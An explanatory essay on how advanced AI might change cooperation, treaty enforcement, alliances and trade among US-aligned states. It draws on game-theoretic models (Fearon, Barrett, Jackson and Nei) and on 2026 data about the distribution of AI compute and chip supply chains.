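# How advanced AI could affect coordination and stability among loosely allied states

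## What is an order of loosely allied states, and who has advanced AI in it?

A loosely allied order is a group of sovereign states that have trade and security agreements with one another but no higher authority to enforce them. The largest example formed around the United States after 1945. Its members in Europe, North America, East Asia and the Pacific trade heavily with one another, and most have a defence treaty with the United States. Any member can leave an agreement, or stay in it and ignore parts of it.

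Advanced AI means AI that does much of the economic, scientific or military work that skilled people do now. It could change what states gain from their agreements and how much they have to fear from each other. Whether that would hold an order of loosely allied states together or break it up is an open question, and depends partly on how the order works today and which of its members have the technology.

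### Anarchy, alliances and regimes

Scholars of international relations use the word *anarchy* to mean the absence of a government above states, not disorder. A company can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, and the court can seize the supplier's assets, but a government has no comparable remedy when an ally breaks a treaty. The International Court of Justice can rule only on states that have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no police to enforce its rulings.

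Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, observed that governments often bind themselves to mutually beneficial agreements even though there is nobody to enforce them. He asked why this happens in some cases but not others.

An *alliance* is an agreement in which states promise one another military help under stated conditions. NATO, the North Atlantic Treaty Organization, has had 32 members since Sweden joined in 2024. Under Article 5 of its treaty, the members regard an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. Even then, each government decides for itself how to respond, because the article requires only "such action as it deems necessary". Article 13 also lets a member leave on a year's notice.

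Trade agreements limit tariffs and other barriers. The World Trade Organization (WTO), with 166 members, keeps a list of the highest tariff each member may charge on each product. It also requires members, with some exceptions, to give every other member the best terms they give to anyone. If a member breaks the rules and will not change its policy, the WTO can authorise the injured government to raise tariffs in return, but it cannot impose fines.

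An organisation like the WTO is part of something broader, which scholars call a *regime*. *After Hegemony* (Keohane, 1984) adopts a definition developed jointly by a group of scholars, in which a regime is the "principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" on one subject. In trade, the principle is a belief that open markets make countries richer, and the main norm is equal treatment of trading partners. The tariff ceilings are rules, and the procedures include decision by consensus and panels that hear disputes. A regime can exist without a formal organisation. Governments ran a trade regime under a tariff agreement from 1948 and founded the WTO only in 1995.

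The United States led the creation of most of these regimes when it was far richer and stronger than its partners. Keohane argued that a regime is easier to maintain than to create, so it may outlast the dominance of the state that built it. That claim is important if AI changes which states are dominant.

### Two kinds of problem

Friendly states with shared interests can still need agreements. They would need none under what Keohane called *harmony*, where each government does what suits it and the others benefit without anyone having to adjust. Trade is seldom harmonious in this sense, even though consumers gain from cheap imports. Imports hurt particular industries, which ask for protection, and a government that grants it pushes the cost onto producers abroad. To avoid this, governments have to act differently than they otherwise would.

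*Cooperation* here means giving something up for a joint gain. The standard model of why this is difficult is the prisoner's dilemma. In the table below, two governments each choose whether to keep tariffs low. The first number in each cell is State A's payoff and the second is State B's. The numbers are invented and show only how each government ranks the outcomes, taking into account its political troubles at home as well as national income.

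| | B keeps tariffs low | B raises tariffs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A keeps tariffs low** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A raises tariffs** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its tariffs low, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by raising its own. If B raises its tariffs, A gets 0 by keeping its own low and 1 by raising them. So A does better by raising tariffs whatever B does, and B can reason the same way about A. They end up with 1 each, though both would have preferred 3. Signing a treaty does not by itself change these payoffs, so each side still has a reason to cheat and needs some way to detect and penalize cheating.

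*Coordination* means matching choices. (Keohane used the word more broadly, for any mutual adjustment of policy.) In the early 1950s the NATO allies wanted rifles that could fire the same cartridge. Britain had designed one of .280 inches, and the United States wanted its own, of 7.62 millimetres. A coordination game captures the situation, again with invented numbers and with the American payoff first:

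| | Britain adopts 7.62 mm | Britain adopts .280 inch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **US adopts 7.62 mm** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **US adopts .280 inch** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Either round is a stable choice once both armies use it, because neither gains by switching alone, and nobody needs to send inspectors. The armies disagree over which round to choose, and the stronger one has an advantage because it can announce its choice and wait, as in NATO's adoption of the American cartridge.

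Many real problems combine a coordination game with a prisoner's dilemma. If several states wanted common safety tests for AI models, choosing the tests would be mostly a matter of coordination. Running them honestly on their own companies' models looks much more like a prisoner's dilemma, because a failed test would delay a profitable product.

### What counts as stability

An order is stable if its members stay, its governments keep their agreements, and its disputes stay short of war. An outside observer can check each condition, and checking them separately is useful because an order often meets some but not others.

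Britain left the European Union in January 2020. The EU lost a large member, but nobody expected fighting, and the two sides signed a new trade agreement and traded under it. Governments have stayed in the WTO, but in December 2019 American vetoes on new judges left its appeals body with too few members to hear cases. From then on, a government that lost a dispute could keep the ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that could not be heard.

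Membership can even survive a war between members. In July 1974 Turkey invaded Cyprus after a coup there that the Greek military government had backed, and Greek and Turkish soldiers fought on the island. Both countries belonged to NATO, and neither left the treaty, though Greece withdrew from the alliance's military command until 1980. But a low rate of departures is weak evidence of stability when leaving is dangerous. The Soviet Union and other members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance in Eastern Europe, invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Czechoslovakia remained a member for another two decades.

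### Who held what in late 2026

American companies had the most capable models on the market. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models from different dates on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led with 368 points. The best *open-weight* model (one whose files anyone can download and run) was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337. An earlier Anthropic model had reached that score 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

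The lag depends on the test. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, uses a different index and found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of six to seven months on hacking and other cyber skills. The longer figure may be the better guide for military purposes. All these comparisons also leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true American lead could be larger.

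A lag of a few months may be tolerable for a state with no frontier model of its own, because no foreign government can easily withdraw a model that is already on the state's own computers. Access to closed models is less secure. Foreign users temporarily lost access to two of them in June 2026, when a US directive led Anthropic to suspend the models.

The gap in *compute*, the processing power that trains and runs AI, is much wider than the gap in models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China (including the chips that China makes itself), and around 18% to everyone else. China's total is uncertain because some of its chips were smuggled in. Epoch AI's median estimate is that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips from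 the American designer Nvidia, about a third of China's compute, but the estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese factories are not close to filling the gap. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

A count by owner gives a similar picture. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, if a country bought the same amount of computing power every year, its share of new sales would fall by 60% a year.

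Spending is just as lopsided. The Brookings policy paper *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure omits much state-funded spending. The same five American companies were on course for more than $700 billion of capital spending in 2026, much of it on AI. The EU's plan for up to seven large AI computing centres totals about €30 billion, at most €10 billion of it public money. *Middle powers* are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI on their own, but they do build models. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025, by its science ministry's account, against 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

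On these figures, China is a distant second in compute. The usual description of the AI world as bipolar, which Segal also uses in *The AI Balance of Power*, therefore fits the models better than the hardware.

But American companies could not have built this lead alone. Nvidia and its American rivals design chips and pay other companies to make them. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, for phones and cars as well as AI, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

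TSMC in turn depends on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML supplies them, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ's *ASML lifts 2026 forecast as surging AI demand boosts new orders*. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* ranks three American firms and Japan's Tokyo Electron in the four places after ASML. South Korea is a leader in the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japan, South Korea and Europe, all in the US-led supply-chain initiative Pax Silica, also provide wafers, optics and materials. Links like these, which few states control and others cannot quickly replace, are called *chokepoints*.

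The United States, the leading state in AI, depends on its allies for parts of the hardware, and they depend on it for models, processors and cloud services. Taiwan is not easily described as an ally. The United States sells it weapons but has had no defence treaty with it since 1980, and most governments do not recognise it as a state.

A state can also host an industry without controlling it. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) divides the supply chain into 14 layers and 137 positions. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine of these positions, but only one involves production on Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Neither local headquarters nor local production proves that a government can direct the industry. Government control is also uncertain in the United States, where private companies own the models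 and most of the compute. Segal warns that such companies could themselves cut weaker states off from models or data in a dispute over taxes or regulation.

### What advanced AI could change

The term "advanced AI" covers some of what the systems of 2026 already do, as well as stronger systems that do not yet exist. One of these is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks that matter economically or militarily. Another is superintelligence, which would surpass people in every field. Segal reports that many leaders of the top AI companies expect superintelligence within three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical. Much of the argument about alliances does not depend on superintelligence, because an AI that did half of an army's planning or a country's engineering would be enough to affect a treaty.

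Such systems could alter four things. The most obvious is *relative power*, given who owns the compute. Segal argues that if AI speeds up the development of better AI, the middle powers may never catch up. Those powers hope that using AI across an economy will count for as much as inventing it. The *value of trade* could rise or fall. If a state's machines can make what it used to import, it has less to lose from a tariff war, and the 3 in the corner of the first table shrinks. But a state that needs foreign chips to run those machines has more to lose.

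The other two concern how governments play the game. In the tables each side sees what the other has done, but real governments have to find out. AI could improve their *information* by searching satellite images or customs records for signs of cheating. It could also help a cheating government forge the records. The *speed of decisions* matters most to alliances, because allies have to consult each other. NATO's 32 member governments act by consensus, so if AI cuts the time between a warning and a response from days to minutes, a member under threat may have to act before the others have met.

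## When do states keep agreements that nobody can enforce?

If two governments play the tariff game only once, both raise tariffs and end up worse off. But real governments trade year after year, and one that cheats now can expect to lose by it later. If the expected loss is large enough, the agreement is *self-enforcing*, meaning that each party keeps it because it would be worse off if it broke the agreement. Much of the theory of cooperation between states is about how large the loss has to be and who would impose it.

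### The price of cheating

The usual labels for the payoffs are T (the temptation to cheat while the other side cooperates), R (the reward when both cooperate) and P (the punishment when both cheat). A fourth payoff, S, goes to a side that cooperates while the other cheats. S matters to a government deciding whether to trust anyone, but it does not affect the decision to cheat.

Suppose each government follows a strategy called *grim trigger*: it cooperates until it catches the other cheating, and then never cooperates again. The *discount factor*, d, is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now, and it lies between 0 and 1. Leaders have a low d if they are impatient or doubt that there will be a next round.

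A government that keeps the agreement gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − d) in total. One that cheats gets T once and P in every later round, worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The deal holds if both governments value next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's.

This assumes that the victim reacts in the next round. If the cheating stays hidden for k rounds, the cheater collects T in each of them before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The table gives the lowest d at which the deal holds in several cases.

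| Case | T | R | P | k | Lowest d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Detection takes two rounds | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Cheating pays more | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Cheating pays more and detection takes two rounds | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 |
| A breakdown hurts less | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cooperation pays more | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

These thresholds are the lowest values of d that can sustain cooperation, because permanent punishment is the harshest threat available in this game. A high d does not guarantee cooperation, because two governments that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat, however patient they are.

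AI could change every term. T probably rises if a few months of secret work could give a state a lasting lead. R rises if AI makes trade and shared research more productive. P could rise or fall, because a breakdown would hurt a state less if its own machines can replace its imports, and more if it needs its partners' chips. The effect on k is also uncertain, because AI can search for violations or help hide them, and a training run is harder to photograph than a missile silo. AI could also affect d, because leaders who expect it to transform the balance of power within a few years have reason to discount whatever comes after.

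Some of these changes can offset one another. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) derived a continuous-time version of the condition, which depends on the discount rate multiplied by the detection lag. If a government's discount rate doubles, it will still keep the deal provided that monitors catch cheating in half the time. Similarly, a government with a d of 0.5 a year would keep the original deal under yearly checks, but if AI raises the temptation from 5 to 9, it will keep the deal only if monitors would catch cheating within about five months.

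Faster detection does not help, though, if the victim can no longer retaliate effectively. Suppose a secret violation gives the cheater such a lead that it would still get 3 or more in every round after being caught. Then no d below 1 is high enough, and the agreement fails even between very patient governments.

### Agreeing on the terms

Governments have to choose an agreement before they can enforce it. There are usually many agreements that they would all prefer to none, but they disagree about which is best. Fearon therefore added a bargaining stage before the repeated game. Two states face two deals, and each holds out for the one it prefers. Neither gets the benefits of cooperation until one gives in. They then play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under the agreed deal.

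Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, as the threshold shows, but slower to reach. Patient states put more weight on the future benefits of a better deal and mind another year of waiting less, so they have more reason to hold out. In one of Fearon's examples, each side gains a fifth more from its own preferred deal than from its rival's, and both discount the future at 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium of the model, the average wait for an agreement is one year, and the chance of a settlement in the first year is 63%. If the discount rate falls to 2%, the same formula gives an average wait of five years and a first-year chance of 18%.

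If a treaty fixed each member's share of the most advanced chips for thirty years, a difference of two percentage points might decide which countries have an AI industry of their own. The same difference would hardly matter in a treaty that lasted one year. Every government would therefore have good reason to hold out for a larger share, even if all of them wanted a treaty and trusted the others to keep it.

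The side that loses least by waiting has the advantage in such a contest. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, reasoned this way about the arms race in a 1955 memo that Fearon quotes. He thought the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, which gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". A government with most of the world's AI compute, and a growing lead, could reason the same way about a treaty to share that compute.

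In the model, states also settle sooner when the agreement will last only a few years. A five-year deal on chips should therefore be easier to reach than a thirty-year one, though the parties would soon have to bargain again. States also settle sooner when going without an agreement does them more harm, as it might after a serious AI accident. In talks among many states, the risk that the others will go ahead without it can also push a holdout to settle. France and Germany used this threat against Britain in the talks that led to the Single European Act of 1986. It would be much less effective against the United States, or against the Netherlands in a deal on chip-making machines, because the others could not easily do without either country.

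A state that bargains for too large a share can make the agreement fragile. If two states divide a joint reward of 6 equally, each has an R of 3 and the threshold is 0.5. If they split it 4 to 2, the threshold for the state that gets 2 rises to 0.75. A weak state may still put up with the unequal split. If a breakdown would leave it with −1 instead of 1, its threshold falls back to 0.5. Fearon uses "power" to mean having little to lose from going without an agreement. By that measure, a country that depends on foreign models and chips is weak, and it is likely to accept poor terms and keep to them, at least until it has an alternative.

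Cold War arms control fits the model fairly well. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and Dulles treated the talks mainly as a contest for public opinion. Serious bargaining began once each side could check on the other from a distance. The 1963 test ban covered atmospheric tests, which both sides could detect, and left out underground tests, for which American senators demanded inspectors. Satellites then let each side count the other's missile launchers, and the main difficulty in negotiating the 1972 SALT I agreement was deciding which missiles to count and how many each side could have. Better ways of monitoring AI might likewise start a long argument over terms.

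Trade talks followed a similar course. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the key concessions only in May 1967, about six weeks before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the Uruguay Round, the largest trade negotiation of the following decades, the United States and the European Community repeatedly let deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

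Cases like these can make enforcement look less important than it is. If governments think a deal would be impossible to enforce, they do not bargain seriously over it, and scholars who study negotiations will miss it. Fearon's prediction about patience is less certain than his general point that bargaining comes before enforcement. The prediction assumes that states must choose between two fixed deals. When negotiators can compromise, some bargaining models still produce long delays and others produce almost none. Fearon illustrated the prediction with historical cases but did not test it systematically, partly because nobody has a good way to measure how much a government discounts the future.

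### Why large treaties tend to achieve little

Threats become harder to believe when an agreement has many members. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), using two models of environmental treaties, where every country benefits from cleaner air whether or not it helped pay for it. In both models, treaties could achieve little more than no cooperation at all when many countries shared the resource.

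An invented example shows how this can happen. Twenty identical states can each adopt a safety measure. A state that adopts it loses 5, and every state, including the adopter, gains 2. No state will act alone, since it would lose 5 to gain 2. If all twenty acted, each would gain 35 overall. Suppose a treaty's members always do what is best for them as a group, and any member can leave.

Suppose there are twenty states, and each one that contributes to a shared effort bears a cost of 5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. A treaty with three members is stable. Each member gets a benefit of 6, for a net gain of 1. If one left, the other two would each get only 4 at a cost of 5, so they would stop contributing, and the one that left would lose its net gain. A treaty with four members is unstable because a member that leaves still gets 6 from the other three at no cost, which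 is more than its net gain of 3 as a member. So only three of the twenty states take part, and the twenty together gain 105 out of a possible 700.

If the cost of the measure rises to 37, the treaty needs nineteen members to be worthwhile, and all nineteen stay because it would end if any one of them left. Participation is almost complete because there is so little to gain from the treaty. The twenty states together could gain at most 60.

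The result depends on the assumptions that the states are alike, outsiders get the full benefit, members respond to a departure by doing whatever then suits them, and nobody pays or punishes anyone else. Repeating the game helps less than the grim trigger suggests, because governments can renegotiate. If one of them cheats, a permanent breakdown would hurt the others too, so they would rather make a new deal than carry out the threat. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that two states can still sustain full cooperation under this stricter test, but three or more may be unable to. Cooperation is often hardest when the potential gains are largest, because deterring free riders then takes penalties so severe that imposing them would hurt the punishers too.

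A near-perfect record of compliance is weak evidence that a treaty has changed much, because governments may be promising only what they would have done anyway. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom make this argument, and both Fearon and Barrett discuss it.

The best-known exception is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its members threatened to stop trading in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. The threat was believable because trade restrictions also protected the members' own industries, which they feared would otherwise lose production to non-members. Members also paid the costs of poorer countries that joined. Barrett doubted that trade restrictions would work as well for climate change, because almost every product involves some emissions and customs officers cannot calculate them all.

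If a treaty prevented a dangerous AI system from being built, every country would be safer, including those that had refused to sign, as in the case of the twenty states. But treaty members could deny outsiders access to advanced chips and closed models. Because so few companies supply the chips, this resembles the ozone case more than the climate one. The threat would be weaker against a state content with older chips and open-weight models.

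### Does a regime need a leading state?

One solution to the twenty-state problem is for a single state to be much larger than the rest. If one state gained 6 from its own measure instead of 2, the gain would exceed the cost of 5, so it would take the measure even if no other state did. This is the basis of *hegemonic stability theory*, which holds that the world economy is most open and stable when one state, the hegemon, dominates it.

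The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that the world economy needs a stabiliser, and only one. *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (Krasner 1976) made the stronger claim that free trade needs a leading power both to begin and to last, and applied it to six historical periods. *International Political Economy* (Cohen 2008) traces the theory to the years after the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates collapsed in the early 1970s, when many people saw the collapse as a sign of American decline and feared for the other regimes the United States had built.

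The theory has a coercive version, in which the hegemon makes others contribute, and a benevolent one, in which it contributes and others benefit. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished the two versions and objected to an assumption they share, that states other than the hegemon cannot organise themselves. A small group can organise itself if each member knows that the arrangement would fail without its own contribution, like the three states in the example above. Snidal concluded that a hegemon's decline could leave states better off as a whole. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, thought his reasoning was unsound but reached much the same conclusion with a different model.

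Keohane objected that hegemonic stability theory explains only who supplies regimes and ignores why states want them. In *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), he compared regimes to contracts between firms that expect to do business for a long time. Regimes mainly give each side a stable idea of what the others will do, which governments still need after the hegemon has weakened. This would explain why regimes often change much later than the balance of power, and why there were more of them in the late twentieth century than under British leadership in the nineteenth. In *After Hegemony*, he added that regimes make cheating easier to recognise, and that they link many issues, so a government caught cheating on one has more to lose.

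The historical evidence for the hegemonic theory is thin. It rests largely on two cases, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after 1945, and statistical tests on trade have given mixed results. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited", but they still think the distribution of power affects what kind of cooperation states choose. In their model, a leading state sets how much effort it demands from its partners, and the others decide whether to join. A very large leader demands a lot from a narrow coalition and builds institutions to run it, while a smaller leader settles for demanding less from a broader one. Institutions in the model speed up the whole game, including the detection of cheating, which amounts to a lower k.

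The United States has a very large lead in AI by share of compute. If that is the right measure of size, the model implies a small group of close partners with demanding rules, and a broader group with looser rules if the American lead shrinks. Keohane's argument is reassuring mainly about older regimes, such as those for trade, which governments only have to maintain. Most rules for advanced AI do not exist yet, and he thought a hegemon often mattered most in creating a regime. A hegemon can also damage a regime it helped build, as the United States did when it blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body.

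### What happened to sanctions coalitions

Economic sanctions are a useful test of these theories because the states imposing them must keep cooperating while each has a reason to stop. Each state loses business by not trading with the target, and any that quietly resumes trade can charge a high price. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, used Fearon's two stages to explain why past sanctions with more international support did not win more concessions.

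The data cover sanctions from 1914 to 1990, and the main tests use 110 cases. Sanctions cost the target an average of about 1% of its national income when one state acted alone, and 3.6% when other states cooperated significantly. But once Drezner controlled for costs and other factors, more cooperation went with smaller concessions unless an international organisation had backed the sanctions, in which case it went with larger ones.

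Drezner concludes by elimination that the pattern comes from governments changing their minds, which he calls backsliding. He found no evidence that bargaining was to blame, either because states seek allies mainly in the hardest disputes or because a coalition has to unite around a principle on which it cannot then compromise. Smuggling by private firms did not explain the pattern either, since the targets of larger coalitions suffered more.

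The American grain embargo of 1980 is his main example. President Carter announced it in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and eight days later the other big exporters promised not to take advantage of it. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% above the market price, and Argentina dropped out. Australia and Canada then increased their sales too. The Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981.

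An organisation can help its members keep up sanctions by compensating those that lose trade, reassuring each that the others are still complying, and giving leaders a way to justify the sanctions to exporters at home. US leadership of sanctions after 1945 made no measurable difference to their outcome, which counts against a simple version of hegemonic stability theory.

The evidence is limited because only 24 cases had an organisation's support, and organisations may tend to back coalitions that would have held anyway. Drezner's estimates also imply that a coalition with such support does better than a single state only if the cooperation is fairly broad. The findings are more compatible with Fearon's emphasis on bargaining than they seem. A group of states counts as a coalition in the data only after its members have agreed to act, so the data mostly omit cases in which governments never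 agreed on terms.

Controls on exports of AI hardware have a similar structure. In 2023 Japan and the Netherlands joined the United States in restricting sales of chip-making machines to China. They did so through national rules rather than an international organisation, and their companies gave up sales in a large market. The Soviet Union could buy grain from half a dozen exporters, but only ASML makes the most advanced chip-making machines, and the Dutch government has never allowed it to sell them to China. With so few suppliers, the partners can easily see whether each is complying, but one government could undo much of the arrangement by changing its policy.

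## Would AI strengthen or weaken the trade that holds alliances together?

Trade may give allies a reason not to desert or attack one another. Jackson and Nei (2015), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, built a model in which no set of alliances is stable unless the allies also trade. If they are right, AI's effect on trade could matter as much to alliances as its effect on weapons.

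### Why alliances without trade fall apart

In the model, every state has a military strength, and alliances link pairs of states. A group of states can attack together if one of them is allied with all the others, because one state has to coordinate the attack. The target gets help from its own allies, except any that join the attackers. The attackers win if their combined strength is more than γ times the defenders' combined strength, so defending is easier than attacking when γ is above 1 and harder when it is below 1. A state is *vulnerable* if some group that can attack together could defeat it.

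Jackson and Nei call a network of alliances *war-stable* if it meets three conditions:

- No state is vulnerable.
- No two unallied states could form an alliance and then, with their allies' help, defeat another state.
- No alliance is superfluous, meaning that a state would become vulnerable if it dropped any of its alliances.

The last condition is there because alliances cost something to maintain, so governments give up those they do not need.

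With three or more states, no network that contains an alliance can meet all these conditions. Suppose A and B are allies. A would drop the alliance unless it needed B's help to avoid defeat by some group led by C. B and C cannot already be allies, because then B could join the attack and A would be vulnerable now. But nothing stops B and C from forming an alliance, and C has good reason to recruit B, because A would then lose a defender, the attackers would gain a member, and A would fall.

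A network of states can be war-stable only if it has no alliances and its two strongest states together could not defeat the weakest.

| Strengths | γ | Two strongest against the weakest | War-stable networks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.5 | 2 against 1.5, so the attack succeeds | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 2 against 2.5, so the attack fails | Only the network with no alliances |
| 4, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 5 against 2.5, so the attack succeeds | None |

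When the states are equal and γ is 1.5, any two can defeat the third. If none are allied, two will ally and attack the third. If all three are allied, two can still attack the third. When γ is 2.5, no attack succeeds, so an alliance wastes money.

If one state's strength rises to 4, it can defeat either of the others on its own, by 4 to 2.5. The two weak states can protect themselves by allying, since the strong state would then need a strength of more than 5 to defeat them. But the strong state can offer one of them a share in the conquest of the other, and their alliance breaks down as in the proof.

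AI could raise or lower γ. Cheap interceptor drones and automatic repair of software flaws would help defenders, while faster discovery of those flaws would help attackers, and nobody knows which effect will be larger. A stronger defence (a higher γ) is also not clearly good for alliances. In the example, raising γ from 1.5 to 2.5 brings peace but removes the states' military reason to be allied, so an order could avoid war and still lose its members.

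AI could also change states' relative strength. A state with a strength of 4 out of a total of 6 has two thirds of the strength, close to the American share of the AI compute added since 2022. Military strength depends on much more than compute, but if it came to follow compute closely, γ would have to be at least 5 in this example for the weakest state to be safe.

### How trade changes the result

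Trade gives states a reason to keep alliances that they do not need for defence. It also gives an attacker something to lose, because conquering a trading partner ends the trade. Jackson and Nei therefore count a state as vulnerable only if its attackers could win and the spoils would also make up for the trade each of them would lose.

Suppose again that three states each have a strength of 1 and γ is 1.5, and that all three are allied and trade with one another. Conquering a state is worth 3, which the attackers share equally, and trade with each partner is worth 2. (These values are invented.) Two states could still defeat the third, but each would gain 1.5 and lose 2 in trade, so neither wants to. Dropping an alliance would also lose them trade, so they keep their alliances and the network is now stable. If AI cut the value of trade with each partner to 1, each attacker would gain 1.5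 and lose only 1, so two states would again have a reason to attack the third.

A much stronger state is harder to deter because it may not have to share the spoils. If one state has a strength of 4 and γ is 1.5, it can attack one of the others alone and win by 4 to 3, even if the remaining state helps the victim. It keeps all the spoils, which are worth 3, so trade with each partner must be worth at least 3 to prevent the attack. If γ is 2.5, the strong state needs another state's help to win, and trade worth 1.5 is enough. Concentrated military power therefore makes trade more important to peace, unless defence is strong enough to offset it.

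Jackson and Nei prove a more general result for equal states. Suppose that each state has d allies, where d is the number that maximises its gains from trade, and that the spoils of a conquest are at most twice the net value of trade with one more partner. Any such network is stable if

γ ≥ (d + 1)/(d − 1)

With two allies each, the states need a defensive advantage, γ, of 3. With ten, they need only about 1.22, so a dense network can remain stable with a small defensive advantage. The threshold always stays above 1, so if AI gave attackers the advantage, this result would no longer guarantee stability, however many allies each state had. Some networks might still be stable.

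AI could also change what a conqueror gains from war. Jackson and Nei point out that a country is a less attractive target if its wealth lies mostly in its people's skills, which a conqueror cannot easily seize. AI may move some of those skills into data centres. But the defenders could erase or wreck a data centre before losing it, and the new owner would need foreign chips to keep it up to date.

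### What changed after 1945

The historical record fits the model well at first sight.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 0.695 (1816–1950) | 0.949 (1950–2003) |
| Average number of alliances per state | 2.5 (1816–1950) | 10.5 (1951–2003) |
| Wars per pair of states per year | 0.00056 (1820–1959) | 0.00005 (1960–2000) |
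| Wars per state per year | 0.012 (1820–1959) | 0.004 (1960–2000) |
| World goods exports as a share of GDP | 7.1% (1950) | 25.3% (2012) |

Measuring wars per pair of states exaggerates the decline in war. The data include 23 states in 1816 and 192 in 2003, and many of the new pairs, such as Fiji and Paraguay, were never likely to fight. The number of wars per state still fell by two thirds. The count of alliances also includes pacts in which states promise only to consult each other.

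Much else changed after 1945, most obviously the arrival of nuclear weapons. Jackson and Nei argue that nuclear weapons alone cannot explain stable alliances, because their proof holds for any distribution of military strength and any advantage to the defence. If every state had nuclear weapons, the model predicts peace with no alliances, but few states have them and alliances are common.

The number of democracies grew too, and democracies rarely fight each other. Jackson and Nei cite research finding that this peace holds only among richer democracies, which also tend to trade more. They think the division into two Cold War blocs explains little of the decline in war, because wars stayed rare after the Cold War ended.

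The answer about nuclear weapons depends heavily on the assumption that governments drop any alliance they do not currently need. A cautious government might keep an alliance it does not need in case the balance of power changes, and then a nuclear guarantee could hold the alliance together even with little trade.

The timing also fits the theory poorly. Wars had already become much rarer in the 1950s, but exports did not return to their 1913 share of world output, 11.9%, until the 1970s. And the high trade of 1913 did not prevent the First World War. Jackson and Nei reply that trade was not yet large enough.

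Jackson and Nei also tested the theory on pairs of states within 1,000 kilometres of each other between 1950 and 2000. Pairs that traded more were much less likely to be at war. Since war interrupts trade, they then looked only at the years in which wars began. More trade was still associated with fewer wars, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for repeated observations of the same pair. Each additional trading partner was associated with roughly 8% lower odds of being at war, but that evidence is also weak.

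A study by Martin, Mayer and Thoenig found that two states were less likely to get into a military dispute if they traded more with each other, but more likely if one of them traded more with the rest of the world. A state with many other trading partners has less to lose from a fight with any one of them. So for an alliance, who trades with whom matters more than a rise in total trade.

### What AI could do to trade

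WTO economists expect AI to increase total world trade. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) gives projections in which AI raises world trade by 34–37% and world GDP by 12–13% by 2040. The trade increase is relative to a world without AI-driven advances, not today's level. The gains come from higher productivity and lower trade costs, for example when software translates a contract or fills in customs forms.

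The scenarios behind the range differ in how far poorer economies catch up in policy and technology. The range is narrow, but that is little evidence of how trade would fare if governments used tariffs and export bans against each other. The WTO says widely shared gains depend on open and predictable trade, among other policies, and Reuters' *AI set to transform global trade, says World Trade Organization report* (2025) highlighted its warning that AI could otherwise widen economic divides.

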